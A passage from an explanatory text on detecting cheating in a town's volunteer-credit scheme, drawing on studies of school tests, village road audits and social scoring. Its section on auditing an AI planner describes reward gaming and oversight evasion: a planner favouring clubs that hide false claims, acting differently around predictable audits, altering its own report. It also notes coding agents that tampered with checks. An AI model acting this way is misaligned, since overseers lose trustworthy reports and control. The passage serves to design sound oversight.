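After reading this research, Chicago's head of schools invited the economists Jacob and Levitt to help choose classrooms for a retest. Three to four weeks after the original test, specially trained staff gave 117 classrooms a different version and guarded the answer sheets (Jacob and Levitt, 2002, *Catching Cheating Teachers*). The table shows how average scores changed. For comparison, pupils normally gain about 15 points in a year.

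| Classrooms | Number | Change in reading | Change in maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 51 | −16.2 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 21 | −8.8 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous tip | 4 | −6.8 | not tested |
| Large gains and ordinary answers | 17 | +0.5 | −3.3 |
| Chosen at random | 24 | −2.3 (both subjects combined) | |

Pupils in the last two groups had no more reason to try on the retest than the suspected teachers' pupils did, yet their scores barely fell. A suspected teacher therefore couldn't easily blame a drop on pupils not trying because the test no longer counted. The retest also cleared teachers whose large gains might otherwise have looked suspicious.

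It also showed that pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong was a much better guide to which scores would fall than identical blocks of answers, which look damning but predicted the falls poorly. A council should similarly test its own detector on clubs it doesn't suspect before it accuses anybody.

The budget covered retests in at most 120 classrooms, although cheating probably occurred in about 200 each year. A few principals and parents refused the retest. The schools investigated 29 classrooms and later began disciplinary action against several staff members. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case of discipline in the previous decade.

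A detector finds only the kinds of cheating that somebody thought to look for, so the council also needs to check claims at random. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested the effect of audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Olken told a randomly chosen group of villages that government auditors would come, which raised their chance of an audit from about 4% to 100%. After construction, his engineers dug samples out of the roads, checked local prices and asked villagers about wages to estimate what each road had cost, then compared that estimate with the village's accounts.

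On average, 24% of the reported spending was missing. The promise of an audit cut this by about eight percentage points, more than enough to make the audits cost-effective according to the working-paper abstract of *Monitoring Corruption*. But officials in the audited villages gave more project jobs to their relatives, so some corruption may have moved to a form the accounts didn't show.

Almost 20% of spending was still missing in villages that were certain of an audit. One likely reason is that auditors mostly found procedural faults and rarely had evidence that would prove theft. Officials faced embarrassment when auditors read their findings at a village meeting, but prosecutions were rare.

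Olken also tried getting villagers to watch the officials. Sending out hundreds of invitations to meetings about the accounts raised attendance by about 40%. The invitations reduced missing wages, since workers know whether they were paid, but not missing materials, and materials made up most of the spending. Anonymous comment forms helped only when schools distributed them, because village leaders could otherwise give them to their supporters. In the town, any survey of housebound residents should therefore bypass the club secretaries.

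*Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) returns to the same experiment and finds that villagers' monitoring did substantially reduce missing spending, but only where no audit was coming. If this is right, residents may watch less carefully when they think auditors are watching for them.

### How many claims to audit

Suppose a false claim is worth 50, which is two and a half hours at 20 per credit, and the fine for making one is 450. If the council audits a share *p* of claims and every audit exposes a false one, the average gain from lying is

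50(1 − *p*) − 450*p* = 50 − 500*p*.

This is zero when *p* is 10%, so people no longer gain by lying once the council audits more than one claim in ten. The town's 500,000 credits equal 200,000 claims of this size. If each audit costs 5, checking a tenth of them, or 20,000, costs 100,000 a year, which is 1% of the fund.

The calculation depends on audits producing proof. If they expose only half of the false claims they examine, the council has to audit 20%. If they expose one in 20, people still gain on average by lying even when the council audits everything. Olken's villages may have been in roughly this position.

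The council could audit less if it raised the fine. With a fine of 4,950, it would need to audit only 1%, but a fine that large could ruin somebody who had made an honest mistake, and many residents couldn't pay it. If the council can collect only 200, it has to audit 20%.

A better way to save money is to check a person's earlier claims after catching a false one. Somebody who makes 40 false claims in a year gains 2,000 if nobody notices. If auditors check 5% of claims, they have an 87% chance of catching at least one of hers. If she then has to repay the 2,000 and pay a single fine of 450, she loses about 135 on average by cheating.

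### When half the suspects are honest

The council could also have a program flag suspicious claims for investigation. Suppose the program catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. Because most claims are honest, even this small error rate produces many false accusations, as the table shows for 10,000 claims.

| Share of claims that are false | False claims flagged | Honest claims flagged | Honest share of flagged claims |
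|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 18% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 51% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 85% |

If 5% of claims are false, about half of the flagged claims are honest. If audits then deter most of the cheats, an even larger share of the flagged claims will be honest, even though the program hasn't changed.

A flag should therefore trigger a human review, not a fine. The town would have to review 18,500 of its 200,000 claims each year. At 15 minutes each, that is about 4,600 hours, or roughly three full-time jobs. If the reviewers are as accurate as the program and their mistakes are unrelated to its mistakes, the share of honest claims among those they reject falls to about 6%. If they just trust the program, the review achieves nothing, so they should look at the evidence before they see why the program flagged the claim.

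Residents also need a way to appeal, with help for those who have no club secretary to vouch for them. A street cleaner who did the work may have more trouble proving it than a well-connected volunteer who didn't. While a case is open, the council can withhold the disputed credits, but it should leave the entitlement floor in place.

### What to publish and what to keep back

Residents have to know what earns a credit, or the credits can't influence what they do, but telling them how the council looks for cheats is riskier. Bevan and Hood argue that targets and their measurement should be "transparent in process and in retrospect but not in real time". They compare this to speed cameras. Drivers can look up where the cameras are but don't know which ones are switched on. The council could publish how it randomly selects claims, without revealing beforehand which ones it will check, and publish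 the results later.

To show why this matters, Bevan and Hood use the case of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 patients. Researchers found that a statistical check on deaths in each practice would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood think he would probably have kept his figures below the threshold for suspicion if he had known it, and that the check would also have put many innocent doctors under suspicion. Similarly, if the council announces that it investigates anyone with more than 300 hours, it should expect cheats to stay just below that number.

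Bevan and Hood also recommend unannounced visits, because people will tell an inspector things that don't appear in the figures. Inspectors of nursing homes in America and Australia nearly always get a useful tip from staff. Bevan and Hood didn't test these proposals, which they expect to reduce gaming but not eliminate it.

The economists Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer studied the effect of keeping rewards uncertain. In their model, a worker knows which of two tasks is easier for her, and would concentrate on it if she knew the pay for each. If she dislikes risk and doesn't know which task will pay more, she divides her effort more evenly.

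Suppose a resident has 10 hours to divide between driving and visiting. At the end of the year the council tosses a coin to decide which activity to pay for, at 40 an hour, and pays nothing for the other. If her satisfaction is the square root of her pay, putting all her hours into one activity gives her an average satisfaction of ½ × √400 = 10. Splitting them evenly guarantees her 200 in pay and a satisfaction of √200, or about 14.1, so she splits them.

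The method works best when the two activities are much more useful together than apart. It doesn't protect unlogged care, which earns nothing whichever way the coin lands. The income of a resident who can do only one of the activities would also depend on the coin, so the council would find it hard to justify using the method for anything important.

Openness about scoring can have benefits that a theory of cheating leaves out. In *Social Scoring Systems for Behavioral Regulation*, Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags analysed the behaviour of 148 people, mostly students, who played a trust game in groups of four. In each round, one player could send up to 10 units to another. The amount doubled on the way, and the receiver decided how much to return. In two versions, receivers who kept too much could drop from grade A towards E, and senders could look up a partner's grade. In one of these, the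 open version, players also saw their own numerical score and the cutoffs between grades. A third version had no scores, only reminders to be fair.

| | Open score | Opaque score | No score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average amount sent, out of 10 | 7.92 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Average share returned | 67% | 59% | 52% |
| Average earnings per round | 14.95 | 13.42 | 13.14 |

Groups with the open score also had smaller gaps in earnings, but their members treated low scorers more harshly. A player with a C received about 6.7 units less than one with an A, compared with 3.5 less under the opaque score. Since trust created the wealth in this game, low scorers had less chance to share in it.

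In the experiment, a computer recorded every move correctly, so players could protect their grades only by returning more money. The result therefore doesn't show that openness is safe when people can cheat. In the town, understanding the score better would also help people fake it, and a cleaner might have a low total because nobody logged her hours. The council should publish the rules for earning credits and let each resident see her own record, but it shouldn't let residents look up one another's totals.

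### Who audits the AI planner

The people who check the planner shouldn't depend on the scheme's success. Bevan and Hood note that Soviet supervisors, who had a stake in the same indicators as the factories they supervised, tolerated or even encouraged gaming. In England, the National Audit Office found in 2001 that nine hospital trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Five of those cases emerged only after outside pressure. Bevan and Hood want a specialised body to check performance data. The town could appoint an outside auditor for a fixed term to publish her findings and report to councillors who don't run the scheme.

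The auditor would need a record of every change the planner makes and a copy of the planner that she can run herself. She could then swap the approval rates of two clubs in the data, leave everything else unchanged, and see where the planner sends the shifts. If the shifts move to the club that now has the higher approval rate, the planner is favouring clubs with lenient secretaries.

If the council rewarded the planner for clean audits, the planner could favour clubs that hide false claims well. Suppose 5% of claims at one club are false and audits catch 90% of them, so the auditor finds fault with 4.5% of the club's claims. At a second club 20% are false, but the members cover for one another so well that audits catch only 10% of those, and the auditor finds fault with 2%. A planner rewarded for clean audits would send volunteers to the second club. Audit findings would fall by more than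 half while the rate of false claims quadrupled. Some coding agents have similarly passed checks on their work by tampering with the checks instead of doing the job.

Leaving audit results out of the objective doesn't fully solve this. If the auditor deletes the false claims she finds and the planner maximises the remaining credits, it still gains from the false claims she misses, so she has to estimate how many there are. With the council's permission, she could plant false claims at each club and count how many her staff catch. At the second club they would catch about one in ten, so a finding of 2% would imply that 20% of claims were false. The planted claims must resemble real ones, and neither the planner nor the secretaries must know which they are. Someone outside the planner's control should also draw the audit sample, because a planner that can predict audits can learn to behave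 differently around them.

### A stopping rule written before launch

Officials whose careers benefit from a scheme, as in Meritown, will usually want to give it another year. The council should therefore decide before launch which results will lead it to stop paying by score.

Suppose the town runs the score for a trial year without rewards and surveys 1,000 randomly chosen residents each quarter, and 60% of them got help the last time they needed it. The main stopping rule could then be:

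*Suspend payment by score if, over four quarters, credits are at least 10% above the trial year and the share of residents who got help is less than two percentage points above it.*

With 4,000 answers a year, the standard error of the change is about 1.1 points. If credits have risen by 10%, a scheme that does nothing for residents has a 3% chance of passing, and one that raises the share by four points has a 3% chance of failing. Both chances would be 18% with only one quarter's answers from each year, which is why the rule uses a full year's answers.

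A flu epidemic or a factory closure could also change how much help people get. The council can allow for this by subtracting the change in a similar town without a score, much as Propper and colleagues did with Scotland. If that town's survey is the same size, a useless scheme's chance of passing rises to about 10%.

Other problems call for different responses.

| What the auditor finds | Over what period | What the council does |
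|---|---|---|
| Credits up by 10%, help up by less than two points | Four quarters | Suspends payment by score |
| More than 20% of randomly checked claims are false | Two quarters running | Lowers the payment per credit |
| More than 40% are false | Two quarters running | Suspends payment by score |
| A protected service is below its minimum | Any week | Restores the previous plan |
| The planner has altered the ledger, the audit sample or its own report | Once | Switches the planner off and returns to the points table |

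The 20% limit matches the earlier payment of 8 per credit, which was best when 80% of credits were real. If only 60% are real, the best payment falls to 6. At 40%, paying 8 does no more good than having no scheme. Suspending the scheme at 60% leaves some margin, which is useful because honest volunteers would probably lose patience before the scheme became worthless.

During a suspension, the town can share the fund equally, which gives every adult 200 a year. It should still honour valid credits for work done before the suspension, so that honest volunteers don't lose money they were counting on. It should check late claims with particular care. The suspension should happen automatically when the auditor publishes her figures, and councillors who want to overrule it should have to vote in public.

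Officials could avoid the main rule by keeping the growth in credits at 9%, so the scheme should also end after three years unless the council votes to renew it. The survey is a harder problem, because once its results can stop the payments, it is no longer truly held out. Officials who want the scheme to continue and residents who earn a lot from it have a reason to influence the answers. An outside body should choose the sample and collect the answers, and the council should keep at least one other indicator, such as emergency call-outs to people who live alone, out of the rule. If the survey improves for a year while the call-outs keep rising, the auditor should investigate the survey.
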